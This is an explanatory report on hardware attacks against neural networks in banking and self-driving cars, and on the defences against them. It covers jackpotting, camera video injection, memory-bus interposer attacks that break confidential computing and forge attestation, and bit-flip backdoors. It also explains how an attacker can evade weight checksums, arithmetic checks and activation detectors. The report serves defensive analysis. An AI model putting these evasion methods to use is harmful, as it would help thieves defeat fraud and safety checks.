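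The FBI's *Increase in Malware Enabled ATM Jackpotting Incidents Across United States* (2026) cites 1,900 reports since 2020 of "jackpotting", in which criminals open a cash machine and make it pay out its cash. Over 700 of these were in 2025, with losses of more than $20 million, or roughly $29,000 per case. The US Justice Department put total losses since 2021 at about $40.73 million (The Hacker News, 2026).

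The thieves usually open the front of the machine with a generic key that anyone can buy. They then take out the hard drive and either copy malware onto it or replace it with another drive. A normal withdrawal needs the bank's approval, but the malware sends commands straight to the cash dispenser without using a card, an account or that approval.

The bank's fraud network therefore never receives a transaction to score. A better network wouldn't have stopped these thefts, and the thieves would have gained nothing by tampering with the existing one. They did need physical access and some technical skill, but different people could provide each. The FDIC OIG, the watchdog of the US agency that insures bank deposits, says that organised crime rings often have some members at the machine and others abroad who send the malicious code.

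A gang known as UNC2891 went further into a bank. The cybersecurity company Group-IB discovered that the gang had connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, to the same network switch as a cash machine. A 4G modem let the gang control the device over the mobile phone network. The Hacker News (2025) reported that nobody knew how the gang had got physical access.

According to TechRadar's *Talk about an unexpected charge*, the bank's monitoring server was contacting the device every ten minutes. After the bank removed the device, the gang still had access through a mail server. The gang aimed to take over the server that handles requests from cash machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UNC2891 Money Mule Network Reveals Full Scope of ATM Fraud Operation* describes three other attacks by the gang, on two Indonesian banks between 2022 and 2024, in which it cloned cards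 and recruited people to withdraw the money.

In some cases UNC2891 went unnoticed for years. Group-IB (2025) traced the gang's earliest break-in to 2017 and found that it had reached dozens of machines, including servers that run a bank's daily business. An intruder with that much access might be able to copy or replace a fraud model like any other file. The gang concentrated on the systems that release cash, which is a quicker way to make money.

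These cases are good evidence of what bank robbers currently prefer, but they don't rule out that someone has attacked a bank's model. The FBI was counting thefts from cash machines, so its figures wouldn't include an altered fraud-detection network. A bank that found one might also choose not to disclose it.

### False video on the customer's own phone

A bank that opens accounts online typically asks the applicant to photograph an identity document and record a short video of their face. One network compares the face with the photo on the document. Another checks whether the video shows a live person rather than a photograph or mask. Some apps run these networks on the phone, and others send the pictures to a server.

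An impostor who applies in someone else's name could attack the phone's chip, but it is easier to install software that replaces the camera's picture with a recorded or computer-generated video of the victim. The app accepts the video as if it came from the camera, while the chip and the networks work normally. Security companies call this video injection.

Injecting a false video is much more practical than disturbing the chip, which takes precise timing and often causes a crash. Injection needs no equipment beyond the phone, and one person can write the software and sell it to others. It also still works if the bank moves the comparison to its own server, because the phone sends the false video there, while a fault in the phone's accelerator would not affect that comparison.

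A hardware attack could still help an attacker prepare. Many banking apps use remote attestation to check whether someone has altered the phone's operating system, and won't run if so. An attacker who defeats the phone's secure boot with a glitch, as researchers did with Tesla's computer, might be able to install the false camera and still pass this check. The fault would affect the start-up software, and the identity network would again only receive false pictures.

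### When someone else owns the server

When a bank rents a server, the operator's staff are among the possible attackers. Confidential computing reduces how much the bank has to trust them. The processor sets up a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE) and encrypts whatever the TEE keeps in main memory, using a key that stays inside the processor. The operator can still stop the bank's program but can't read its data.

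Before the bank sends anything secret, it has to make sure that the TEE is genuine:

1. The bank starts its program on the rented server, without the model or any customer data.
2. The processor performs remote attestation, signing a statement of its hardware and the software in the TEE.
3. The bank checks that the signature traces back to the chipmaker and that the software is its own.
4. The bank sends the key that decrypts its model, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.

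Everything after the second step depends on the key used to sign the statement. Anyone who steals the key can sign a false statement, and the bank will then send its model to an unprotected machine.

Intel sells two kinds of TEE for servers. SGX protects part of a program, and TDX protects a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. AMD's SEV-SNP also protects virtual machines. A model that runs on a GPU would have to leave these protected areas, so NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, 2025).

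### Three attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs that all use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The interposer connects to the memory bus, the wires that carry data between the processor and the memory.

The attacks exploit a shortcut in the encryption. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. Suppose a fraud program stores each decision at one address, where "approve" is encrypted as K7 and "block" as 2Q. Someone who records K7, K7, 2Q, K7 can tell that the third decision was different from the others. If they made one of the K7 payments and know it was approved, they can read all the other decisions without the key.

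Intel's earlier version of SGX, for home computers, didn't have this weakness. Its encryption changed with every write, so repeated data looked different each time (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). But that version protected only a few hundred megabytes of memory, and a server may need to protect a terabyte. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) reports that the stronger encryption would severely slow such a server. *TEE Anchor* concludes that the remedy is to change the encryption circuit inside the processor, which an owner can't do.

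| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and changed SGX memory; broke SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Stole SGX's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Stole keys that let them forge SGX and TDX attestation; stole signing keys from SEV-SNP; passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation without protection |

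Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is the only one of the three that interferes with the memory. Its interposer makes two addresses point to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address they are allowed to use. Intel acknowledges that this let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory at will. If a bank ran its model there, an attacker could presumably read and alter the weights. The interposer works only with DDR4 memory, although SecurityWeek reports that the researchers thought a more advanced version might work with the newer DDR5.

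WireTap and TEE.fail read memory traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes how WireTap recovered the key SGX uses for attestation. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the method to DDR5 memory and attacked fully updated Intel servers. With the stolen key, they could falsely attest that an unprotected machine was protected. They told The Hacker News (2025) that such an attacker could read a customer's data and return wrong results. A bank deceived this way would expose its model to the attacker and could no longer trust the decisions it got back.

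Chuang and colleagues bypassed the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs without breaking the encryption. Goodin explains that a GPU's attestation isn't tied to a particular virtual machine, so the researchers presented one from a GPU in another computer as their own. The work could then run unprotected while the customer saw a valid certificate.

### Who could carry them out?

These attacks require someone to open a server and, in most cases, to control its operating system too. Some of the operator's staff could do both. A fraudster outside the data centre can do neither, and another customer on the same server can't install an interposer. According to KU Leuven, the attack could come through maintenance staff or state surveillance and would leave no trace.

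The equipment is no longer much of an obstacle. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that listening to a memory bus would cost about $170,000, but they built their own setup with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Goodin reports that one version fits in a briefcase, and that the attacker doesn't have to reconnect it after stealing the key.

A thief could also buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to make another machine look protected. The attack would work only if the bank then sent its work to that machine. This is easy to arrange in the blockchain services that Chuang and colleagues studied, where strangers can join with their own servers. It is much harder when a bank rents from a large cloud company, because someone inside the company would have to redirect the bank's work. *TEE Anchor* similarly argues that guarded data centres resist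 these attacks better because few people can get in.

The researchers tested their attacks on copies of the services' systems. The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack. Goodin lists finance among the industries that rely on TEEs, but none of the test targets he describes was a bank.

### What the chipmakers replied

AMD and Intel replied that physical attacks are outside the threat model of these products. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both rule out a fix. Intel said it would not list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but it recommended an integrity-checking mode on its newer server processors as extra protection against Battering RAM. That mode does not stop a device that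 only reads memory traffic, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope.

NVIDIA told Goodin that physical security, together with protections such as TDX, reduces the risk to its GPUs. But he found that NVIDIA had also claimed its confidential computing protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers". A bank that relied on that claim when choosing a supplier would have overestimated the protection it was buying.

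A company may fix an attack even if its threat model excludes it. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces updates for a different physical attack on SEV-SNP, which AMD also considers out of scope. AMD could fix that attack with new firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip's own components. Intel, however, has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so servers with those processors will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

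The researchers therefore advise customers to find out where the server is. Some TEE services now check that a machine belongs to a known cloud, or accept only listed processors. A bank buys confidential computing so that it doesn't have to trust the operator, so relying on the operator to guard the server partly defeats the purpose.

An operator may not need a circuit board. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack on SEV-SNP in which a malicious cloud host alters the server's start-up firmware. The host can then read protected memory and forge attestation. AMD treats that firmware as untrusted in its threat model, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand this attacker. AMD does fix flaws of this kind. Its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, for example, offers a remedy for an attack by the software that manages virtual machines. Fabricked is more serious for a bank because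 a rogue administrator could use it without entering the building.

### Would the bank notice?

Suppose an attacker does manage to alter a fraud network. What they can steal depends on how long the bank takes to notice. Take an invented bank that handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its network catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments:

frauds caught: 0.80 × 1,000 = 800
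false alarms: 0.005 × 999,000 = 4,995
total alerts: 5,795

That is about one alert every 15 seconds. If a fault makes the network score everything as genuine, the alerts stop, and staff should notice within minutes. Until they switch to a backup, the bank misses about 33 frauds an hour that it would normally catch.

A backdoor that lets through ten payments in a day reduces the alerts from 5,795 to 5,785. Chance alone typically changes a daily count like this by about its square root, which here is 76. Weekends, paydays and holidays cause larger swings, so nobody watching the number of alerts would notice a drop of ten.

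Even if the backdoor let through ten payments every day, the bank would need about 230 days to detect it from the alerts. Averaging over n days reduces the random variation to 76/√n, so it takes that long for a drop of ten to be twice the variation, a common threshold for taking a change seriously.

The bank can measure the effect better from the frauds that customers report afterwards. Normally the network misses 200 frauds a day, with a typical variation of √200, or about 14. The backdoor raises the average to 210. Ten extra frauds on a single day are within the normal variation, but ten extra every day become detectable after about eight days of complete reports. The reports arrive late because people may not check their statements for weeks. A patient fraudster would therefore use the backdoor rarely, or for a few large payments.

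Less precise damage is easier to see. If an attacker flips a few bits and the network catches 70% of frauds instead of 80%, the number it misses rises from 200 to 300 a day. One day's reports would show that something was wrong, although not that the cause was a chip.

### What limits the loss

Banks don't usually let a network decide alone. Written rules also reject a payment if, for example, the card is on a list of stolen cards or the customer has reached a spending limit. These rules are separate from the network's weights, so a backdoor in the weights doesn't disable them.

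Suppose the invented bank limits each card to $500 a day. A fraudster who passes ten payments daily, each with a different stolen card, gets at most $5,000 a day. If customers take 30 days to report a fraud and the bank needs eight days of reports before it can stop the backdoor, the backdoor runs for 38 days and costs up to $190,000. Without the limit, ten payments of $50,000 would cost $500,000 on the first day.

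Reconciliation, in which the bank compares its records with those of other banks, card companies and its own cash counts, is less helpful here. It exposes a jackpotted cash machine, because cash is missing and no account has been debited for it. But when a backdoor lets a fraudulent card payment through, all the records agree, because the bank has charged the customer and the shop has received the money. Only the customer knows that they didn't buy anything.

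Limits also protect the bank only if the attacker can't change them. An intruder who takes over a server, as the GPU attacks made possible, could also change any rules that run on it. The bank then depends on checks elsewhere, such as limits set by the card company. Large transfers between businesses are the most dangerous case, because the bank can't apply a $500 limit without blocking them. Banks often require a second person to approve these transfers, and that person can stop a payment that the network wrongly approved.

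For ordinary card payments, the fraudster's reward looks small for the effort. At $5,000 a day, a fraudster using the backdoor would need about six days to make what thieves got from an average cash-machine jackpotting case in 2025. The fraudster would also need a supply of stolen cards and access to the bank's model or hardware, while the jackpotting thieves mostly needed malware and a key they could buy online.

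## Which technical defences work, and what do they cost?

Spending limits and second approvals reduce a bank's losses after its network starts making wrong decisions. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian, the mistake can't be corrected later, so the car's defences have to catch a fault within a fraction of a second. Researchers have designed checks that add only a few per cent to the network's running time, and most of these checks work well against random faults. An attacker who knows how a check works can often evade it, unless it depends on a secret or runs somewhere the attacker can't reach.

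### Checking the weights

Weights don't change between inferences, which makes them the easiest part of a network to check. Before delivery, the maker calculates a short number, called a checksum or hash, from the weights and stores it safely. The device repeats the calculation while it is in use. If the results differ, the device reloads the weights from a trusted copy.

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) checks for bit flips in the layers most sensitive to them. Its hash combines each weight in a layer, one at a time, with a running value, then looks up the next running value in a scrambled table of the numbers 0 to 255. Changing one weight always changes the final value, but if several weights change, there is a 1 in 256 chance that a later change cancels the effect of an earlier one. In tests, the hash detected every attack that used Rakin and colleagues' bit search, with no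 false alarms.

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, use a simpler method that adds up the weights in groups and stores only two bits of each sum. They chose those two bits to reveal changes in a weight's leftmost bit, which the search nearly always attacks. If a sum is wrong, the device sets the whole group to 0 and carries on without waiting for a clean copy. This works because most weights are close to 0 anyway. After ten flips had cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.18%, zeroing the affected groups brought it back to between 57% and 66%, depending on their size. (The paper's abstract says "above 69%", which its results don't support.)

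Reloading restores full accuracy but takes longer. If a car's storage delivers 500 megabytes a second, a 25-megabyte network takes 50 milliseconds to reload, during which a car at motorway speed travels 1.5 metres. This delay is usually acceptable. But if another program is still hammering the same weak memory cell, the fresh copy may soon be corrupted too.

A third option is to repair the weights in place. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) hides an error-correcting code in the lowest bits of weights in layers that tolerate small changes, so the code takes up no extra memory. In one test, 500 chosen bit flips reduced a ResNet-18 for small photographs to 10.1% accuracy, and the repair restored it to 94.9%. In a ResNet-18 for larger photographs, accuracy stayed at 1.5% after the repair because the code covered only a tenth of the model and the flips had damaged the rest. The method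 also assumes that the bits holding the code stay intact.

All three methods leave the calculation itself unchecked. They would miss a glitch in a multiplier or *GPUBreach*'s attack on the GPU's math library.

### Checking the arithmetic

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices, and there is a cheap way to check the results. Take a layer with two neurons, whose weights are 1 and 2 for one neuron and 3 and 4 for the other. If both inputs are 1, the outputs are

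1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3
3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 7

and they sum to 10. The device can get the same total another way. It adds up the weights for each input, which gives 4 and 6, and multiplies these column sums by the inputs:

4 × 1 + 6 × 1 = 10

Now suppose a fault turns the weight 2 into 10. The outputs become 11 and 7, which sum to 18. The column sums still give a predicted total of 10, so the check detects the error. The check can detect a damaged weight only if the device calculated the column sums before the fault. If it calculated them afterwards, they would be 4 and 14, both totals would be 18, and the check would miss the fault. It detects an error in the multiplication itself in either case.

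Engineers call this algorithm-based fault tolerance. A second total can locate the error, as *V-ABFT* (2026) explains. This total adds 1 times the first output to 2 times the second. The correct result is 3 + 14 = 17, but the faulty outputs give 11 + 14 = 25. Both totals are too high by 8. Dividing the second total's error by the first's gives 8 ÷ 8 = 1, so the error is in output 1. Subtracting 8 from that output repairs it. If two outputs were wrong, the same calculation could point to the wrong place.

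For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the basic check adds 1,000 multiplications to the layer's one million. The actual overhead is higher because the chip also has to move the data. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) cites a GPU scheme that slows 32-bit multiplication by 8.89% on average. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) cites another that also corrects errors, with an overhead of 24%. Language models already spend much of their time waiting for memory, so *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) recommends checking only selected layers.

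With integers, the check's two totals must agree exactly. Floating-point numbers are rounded at each step, so the totals differ slightly even on a working chip, and the device has to ignore small differences. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) measured this effect for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. The usual formula for the tolerance fails at this precision, so Khosla ran 20,000 fault-free multiplications on a GPU to set a tolerance meant to give one false alarm in a million.

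With that tolerance, the check caught 304 of 400 flips of a single exponent bit (76%), short of the 90% target Khosla had set beforehand. It caught none of 600 cases with flips in the lowest mantissa bits. From the paper's figures, a single output had to be wrong by about 13 to trigger the check, when a typical output was about 21. Missing the mantissa flips is mostly harmless, but an undetected error of 10 in an output of 21 could change a close decision.

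Even one false alarm per million multiplications can be too many. A network that does 100 such multiplications per picture, at 30 pictures a second, would raise one about every five and a half minutes. A car could repeat the calculation after each alarm, but it couldn't stop every time.

Khosla flipped bits in finished results, and real faults may look different. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* notes that single bit flips are a minority of the faults in a GPU's logic gates. Khosla also cites a study by Ma and colleagues in which a 32-bit version of the check missed 14 of 15 faulty computers in real use, apparently because the errors were too small to stand out from rounding.

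### Watching how the network behaves

A matrix check ends before the activation function runs, so it would miss the fault in *DeepLaser*, where skipping a jump instruction made a neuron output 0. Other defences check for activations that are unusual for the network.

The simplest defence is to limit the values that each layer can produce. Li, Hari and colleagues recorded the range of each layer's values on ordinary inputs, added a margin of 10%, and treated anything outside that range as a fault. In the payment example, this check would flag a neuron that normally outputs less than 1 when its total jumped to 328. In three image classifiers, the check caught 92.5% of the random flips that would have changed the answer. A later version, Ranger, corrects the value and continues, much as ReLU6 does. The tests used floating-point networks, and limits should help less with 8-bit weights because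 a flip changes them much less.

*Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks* (Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues, TU Delft, 2021) describes a detector that counts how many neurons in each layer output more than 0 and raises an alarm if the share is far from normal. The paper reports "coverage" typically above 96%, but this figure counts harmless faults that the detector missed as covered. For example, one random fault in AlexNet, an older image classifier, changed the top answer in 17 of 1,000 trials. The detector caught only 9 of those 17 (53%), but coverage was 99.2% because only the 8 it missed counted as uncovered. It did best with ten faults per trial in GoogleNet, a deeper network, where it caught 94% of the harmful cases.

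With the best settings, the detector also raised false alarms on 1.6% to 3.8% of undisturbed pictures. At 30 pictures a second, even 1.6% means about one false alarm every two seconds. Köylü and colleagues suggest checking each alarm by having the device run the network on a stored reference picture and compare every output with the correct value. If nothing is wrong with the network, the outputs match exactly.

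The paper reports that this test detected practically all harmful faults, but the method made that result almost inevitable. The researchers compared each picture's outputs with the correct outputs for the same picture, so any fault that changed the answer also changed the numbers being compared. In a car, the reference picture would differ from the road ahead, and processing it might not use the damaged weight. A better guide to the test's performance is that a single fault changed some output in 64% to 84% of trials.

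Comparing all the outputs exactly is still much stronger than comparing only the final answers. The flipped bit in the earlier sticker example barely changes the scores of ordinary signs, but an exact comparison would reveal it unless the neuron outputs 0 for the reference picture. The comparison works only if healthy hardware always gives identical results. Khosla found that one GPU did so in all 44 of his tests, but warned against assuming the same of other hardware.

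### Doing the work twice

A device can also run the whole calculation twice and compare the results, or run it three times and take a majority vote. This catches almost any temporary fault that affects only one run. It doesn't catch a damaged weight that every run reads from the same memory, so each run needs its own copy of the weights.

These defences slow the network down. *FT-Transformer* (2025) measured the slowdown for part of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Doing the computation twice added 62.5% to the running time, limiting selected values added 14.3%, and a checksum for the matrix multiplications added 10.5%.

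The following table compares the defences whose fault detection rates researchers have measured. A "harmful" fault is one that changes the network's answer. The rates aren't directly comparable because the tests used different faults and networks.

| Defence | Faults tested | Detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Chosen flips in weights | All attacks | Under 1% |
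| Two-bit sums of weights | Ten chosen flips in ResNet-18 | 96% of flips | 1.8% (simulated) |
| Checksum on 16-bit arithmetic | One exponent bit in a result | 76% | About 9% in a 32-bit scheme |
| Limits on activations | Random flips inside the chip | 92.5% of harmful faults | Negligible for Ranger |
| Counting active neurons | One to ten random faults in weights | 53% to 94% of harmful faults | Under 2% |
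| Reference picture | One random fault in weights | 64% to 84% of all faults | 100% if run after every inference |

Some of the small control chips in cars already use duplication. Two processor cores run the same program, often a few clock ticks apart, and a circuit compares their outputs at every step. If the outputs differ, the chip resets or switches to a safe state. With this delay, a single brief disturbance hits the two cores at different points in the program, so they are unlikely to make the same mistake.

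Engineers designed paired cores to catch accidental faults, and an attacker can exploit what the cores share. Both may read the same corrupted weight from memory and agree on the wrong result. A voltage glitch can disturb both cores at once, or the circuit that compares their results. In *Safety ≠ Security*, Wiersma and Pareja (2017) tested safety-certified car microcontrollers with fault injection and concluded that the certification didn't make them secure against it.

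The same caution applies to protection inside the chip. Li, Hari and colleagues cite a design that uses three copies of each latch, a small storage element. It makes failures from random particles a million times rarer but needs 3.5 times the area. Protecting each latch only as much as it needs makes these failures 100 times rarer and adds about 20% to the latch area. But these figures assume that one particle strikes one spot, whereas an electromagnetic pulse may hit all three copies.

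Repeating a check in software slows down an attacker who has plenty of time but doesn't stop them. Kühnapfel and colleagues got past the start-up check on Tesla's Hardware 4 about once in 206 attempts. If the chip made the comparison twice and each comparison needed its own glitch, both glitches would succeed about once in 42,000 attempts. At 33 attempts a second, that would take about 21 minutes instead of six seconds. To stop someone working in their own garage, the chip would also have to limit the number of attempts or make the timing unpredictable.

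### Sensors and enclosures

Other defences try to detect the attack itself. A voltage sensor resets the chip when the supply dips or rises too far. A light sensor on the silicon is normally in the dark, so any light means that someone has opened the package. These sensors can stop an attack before it causes a wrong answer, but each detects only certain methods. A light sensor will not detect an electromagnetic pulse, which passes through a closed package, and a voltage sensor may miss a pulse that strikes another part of the chip.

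It is also hard to choose how sensitive a voltage sensor should be. An accelerator draws much more power when it starts a heavy calculation, which makes its supply voltage dip slightly. If the sensor reacts to these dips, it will keep resetting a healthy computer, but if it ignores them, it can miss a small glitch caused by an attacker. A false reset at a payment terminal delays one customer, but it is more dangerous in a car that is overtaking, because the car loses camera frames when it most needs them.

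A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds the electronics with a mesh of fine wires. If someone drills or cuts through the mesh, a battery-powered circuit erases the secret keys. This suits a payment terminal, because it holds keys worth stealing and the bank can easily replace it. An enclosure around a server's memory would make it harder to fit the interposers that defeated confidential computing. In a car, the enclosure would have to withstand years of heat and vibration, and mechanics would need a way to service the computer without erasing its keys.

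### What a start-up check proves

Secure boot checks the software's signature only when the device loads it. If a bit flips in the car's working memory an hour later and changes one of the neural network's weights, the signed file in storage is still intact, but the network uses the wrong weight until the car restarts or another check finds the error.

Remote attestation usually has the same gap, because a server normally reports the measurements it took when it loaded the software. Measuring the weights again every minute would reduce the gap to a minute, but it would still miss a one-second attack between two measurements. Li, Rakin and colleagues therefore check the weights each time the processor fetches them.

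A signature also doesn't show that the network is safe. If a supplier plants a backdoor and the carmaker signs the finished file, secure boot will protect the backdoor from changes. Both methods fail if an attacker defeats the hardware that does the checking, as researchers did with Tesla's computer and Intel's servers.

These checks are still worth having because they prevent many easier attacks. Without secure boot, an intruder could permanently install an altered network by replacing a file. With it, they need a glitch, a stolen signing key or a change in memory that disappears when the device restarts.

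### When the attacker knows the defence

The simplest way to get past a sum is to make two errors that cancel. Suppose a group contains the 8-bit weights 20, −5, 7 and 3, which sum to 25. Flipping the leftmost bit turns 20 into −108 and −5 into 123:

−108 + 123 + 7 + 3 = 25

Checking the sum of a group of weights can miss an attack whose errors cancel. If an attack changes the weights 20, −5, 7 and 3 to −108, 123, 7 and 3, the sum is still 25. Li, Rakin and colleagues therefore use a secret key to decide which weights to subtract instead of add. If the key subtracts only the second weight, the original sum is 20 + 5 + 7 + 3 = 35. After the attack it is −108 − 123 + 7 + 3 = −221, so the check detects the change. If the key adds both altered weights or subtracts both, the errors still cancel. The grouping is also secret, so an attacker can't easily choose two weights from the same group whose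 errors would cancel.

The researchers tested this by adding ten flips meant to cancel the original ten. The detector missed many more of the flips without the secret grouping, but with it performed about as well as against the ordinary attack. An attacker could instead flip only the second bit from the left, which the two-bit sums detect less well. However, doing similar damage to a small network this way took about 30 flips rather than 10. Storing a third bit of each sum catches these flips too.

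The arithmetic check has the same weakness. In the two-neuron layer, changing the 2 to 10 and the 4 to −4 leaves the column sums at 4 and 6, so the totals agree for every input. The weighted total used to locate errors would reveal this change, but an attacker who can alter three weights in a column can satisfy both totals. A check that adds a secret, random selection of the outputs is harder to evade. Freivalds' test, a method for checking matrix products that *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* also cites, uses this idea. Each random selection has at least a 50% chance of exposing a wrong result, so the chance that ten independent selections all miss it is at most 1 in 1,024.

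Rahaman and colleagues measured how much secrecy strengthens their error-correcting code, which can repair only a limited number of errors in each block of weights. Without the code, 26 flips were enough to wreck a language model. With it, an attacker who knew which weights shared a block needed about 600 errors, 23 times as many. When a secret key scattered the weights among the blocks, even 1,300 errors did no lasting harm. An attacker who had the key could defeat the code again, though each error did less damage than in an unprotected model.

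An attacker may also look for weights that the defence doesn't cover. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers they check, but they test their hash with a search that isn't designed to avoid those layers. Hashing every layer would close this gap, but the overhead would grow with the number of layers. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) introduces a different way to choose which sign bits to flip, and its attacks fully or largely got past the earlier defences it tested. A high detection rate against one search method is therefore weak evidence that a defence will detect attacks found by another.

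Limits on activations have a similar weakness. The sticker backdoor works with a moderately large weight and can keep every activation within the normal range. *ReaLM* (2025) tolerates small errors to avoid repeating calculations that would give the same answer. This is sensible for accidental errors, but a knowledgeable attacker can try to keep the errors just below the threshold.

Finally, the attacker can disable the detector. Köylü and colleagues point out that one fault could make the processor skip a step in the detector while another changes the network. They consider this impractical because the two faults have to be synchronised, and a badly timed one is likely to set off an alarm. Changing a stored setting is easier. If the detector needs a warning from at least one layer, an attacker can stop it from ever raising an alarm by increasing that minimum above the total number of layers.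 The settings therefore need better protection than the weights.

How much it helps to keep a detector's key or settings secret depends on the attacker. Someone limited to a few Rowhammer bit flips can't reach a key or setting stored inside the processor. An intruder who controls the whole computer can rewrite the detector, so it has to run on separate hardware. A car's owner can glitch that hardware too, or try to recover its secret key through a side channel, though masking can make the key harder to recover. Secrecy is therefore most useful against remote attackers.

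### Choosing defences for a car

A self-driving car has to process each picture before the next one arrives. At 30 pictures a second, that leaves 33 milliseconds. Suppose the network takes 25. A checksum that adds 9% to the running time brings this to about 27 milliseconds, which fits. If duplication adds 62.5%, the total is about 41 milliseconds, which is too long. The car would then need a faster chip or a second one, and either would use more power and produce more heat.

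ECC memory, a hash of all the weights and 8-bit arithmetic with exact checksums therefore give a car the most protection for the overhead they add. Limits on activations add little more overhead and cover the step after the multiplication. The car can also run the network on a reference picture once a second. This adds one inference for every 30, or about 3% more work, which the computer can spread over the spare time between several camera pictures.

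The small program that makes the final braking decision is a better candidate for paired processors than the whole network, because it needs far less computation. When a check fails, the car needs a safe response. Köylü and colleagues suggest telling the driver that automated driving is about to switch off. In a robotaxi, a backup computer has to stop the car, so that computer needs its own power supply and copy of the weights. Secure boot and glitch sensors matter more in cars than in most other machines, because a car's owner has unlimited time alone with the hardware.

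### Choosing defences for a bank

A bank's server has more time and power than a car's computer, and few people have physical access to it. A few extra milliseconds to approve a payment don't matter, so the bank can hash every weight and check the arithmetic. It should keep ECC enabled and not run untrusted programs on its GPUs. If it rents the machines, it should find out who can physically open them and use attestation before sending them a model.

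The bank can also repeat its most important decisions on a second machine. Scoring the largest 1% of payments twice adds only about 1% to the work. Comparing the scores as well as the decisions would reveal smaller changes, provided the bank allows for rounding differences between the machines. The second machine should load its own copy of the weights and have different administrators. Otherwise, an intruder or insider who alters one copy can alter the other too.

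## What do the rules for vehicles and banks require?

Regulators largely let carmakers and banks choose these defences. To sell a new model in Europe, a carmaker has to assess how attackers could tamper with its electronics, and payment terminals have to resist attackers who open them. But none of the main rules specifically requires a company to test what happens when an attacker flips bits in a neural network. Whether anyone runs such a test depends largely on how engineers rate the risk, and the methods in the main vehicle cybersecurity standard can give the same voltage glitch a rating of "very low" or "high".

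### Malfunction, misjudgement and attack

Different vehicle standards cover different causes of failure. ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety, covers malfunctions. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that these include systematic faults, such as design mistakes, and random hardware faults. Engineers rate each dangerous event by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent harm. These ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest.

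A network can also misread a sign in fog while its hardware works correctly. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers weaknesses like this.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in a car's AI. It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't go into the details of deep neural networks, and ISO already plans to revise it.

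ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks, and ISO/SAE (2021) presents it as a basis for managing cybersecurity risk throughout a company. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. UN Regulation 155 also covers attacks and is binding in the EU and other places that apply it. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, notes that the regulation's requirements closely match those of ISO/SAE 21434.

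| Document | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | A particle flips a bit in a weight |
| ISO 21448 | Functions that work as designed but not well enough | The network misreads a sign in fog |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Both of these, for AI | Either example |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks | Someone flips the same bit on purpose |
| UN Regulation 155 | Attacks, as a condition of approval | Someone flips the same bit on purpose |

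Two teams can therefore be responsible for handling the same flipped bit. The safety team knows how to measure what a fault does to the car, but assumes that faults occur at random. The cybersecurity team considers attackers, but may know little about which weights matter, so both teams can easily miss an attack on the weights.

ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't obviously close this gap. A draft from August 2024 includes an annex on where ISO 26262 doesn't suit machine learning, with sections on the parts of ISO 26262 about systems and software but none on the part about hardware. ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into targets for its AI. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this hasn't happened for cars that drive themselves in some conditions and hand control back to a person in others.

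### What UN Regulation 155 requires

Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a carmaker can't get a model approved without a thorough assessment of its cybersecurity risks. The regulation includes a list of threats, and the authority has to refuse approval if the carmaker hasn't considered all of them. Several match attacks on driving computers:

| Threat in the regulation | Example | Required response |
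|---|---|---|
| Manipulating electronic hardware | An implant that repeats a glitch at every start | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |
| Extracting cryptographic keys | Reading keys after a glitch | Store keys securely |
| Extracting proprietary software | Copying the weights | Control access to data and code |
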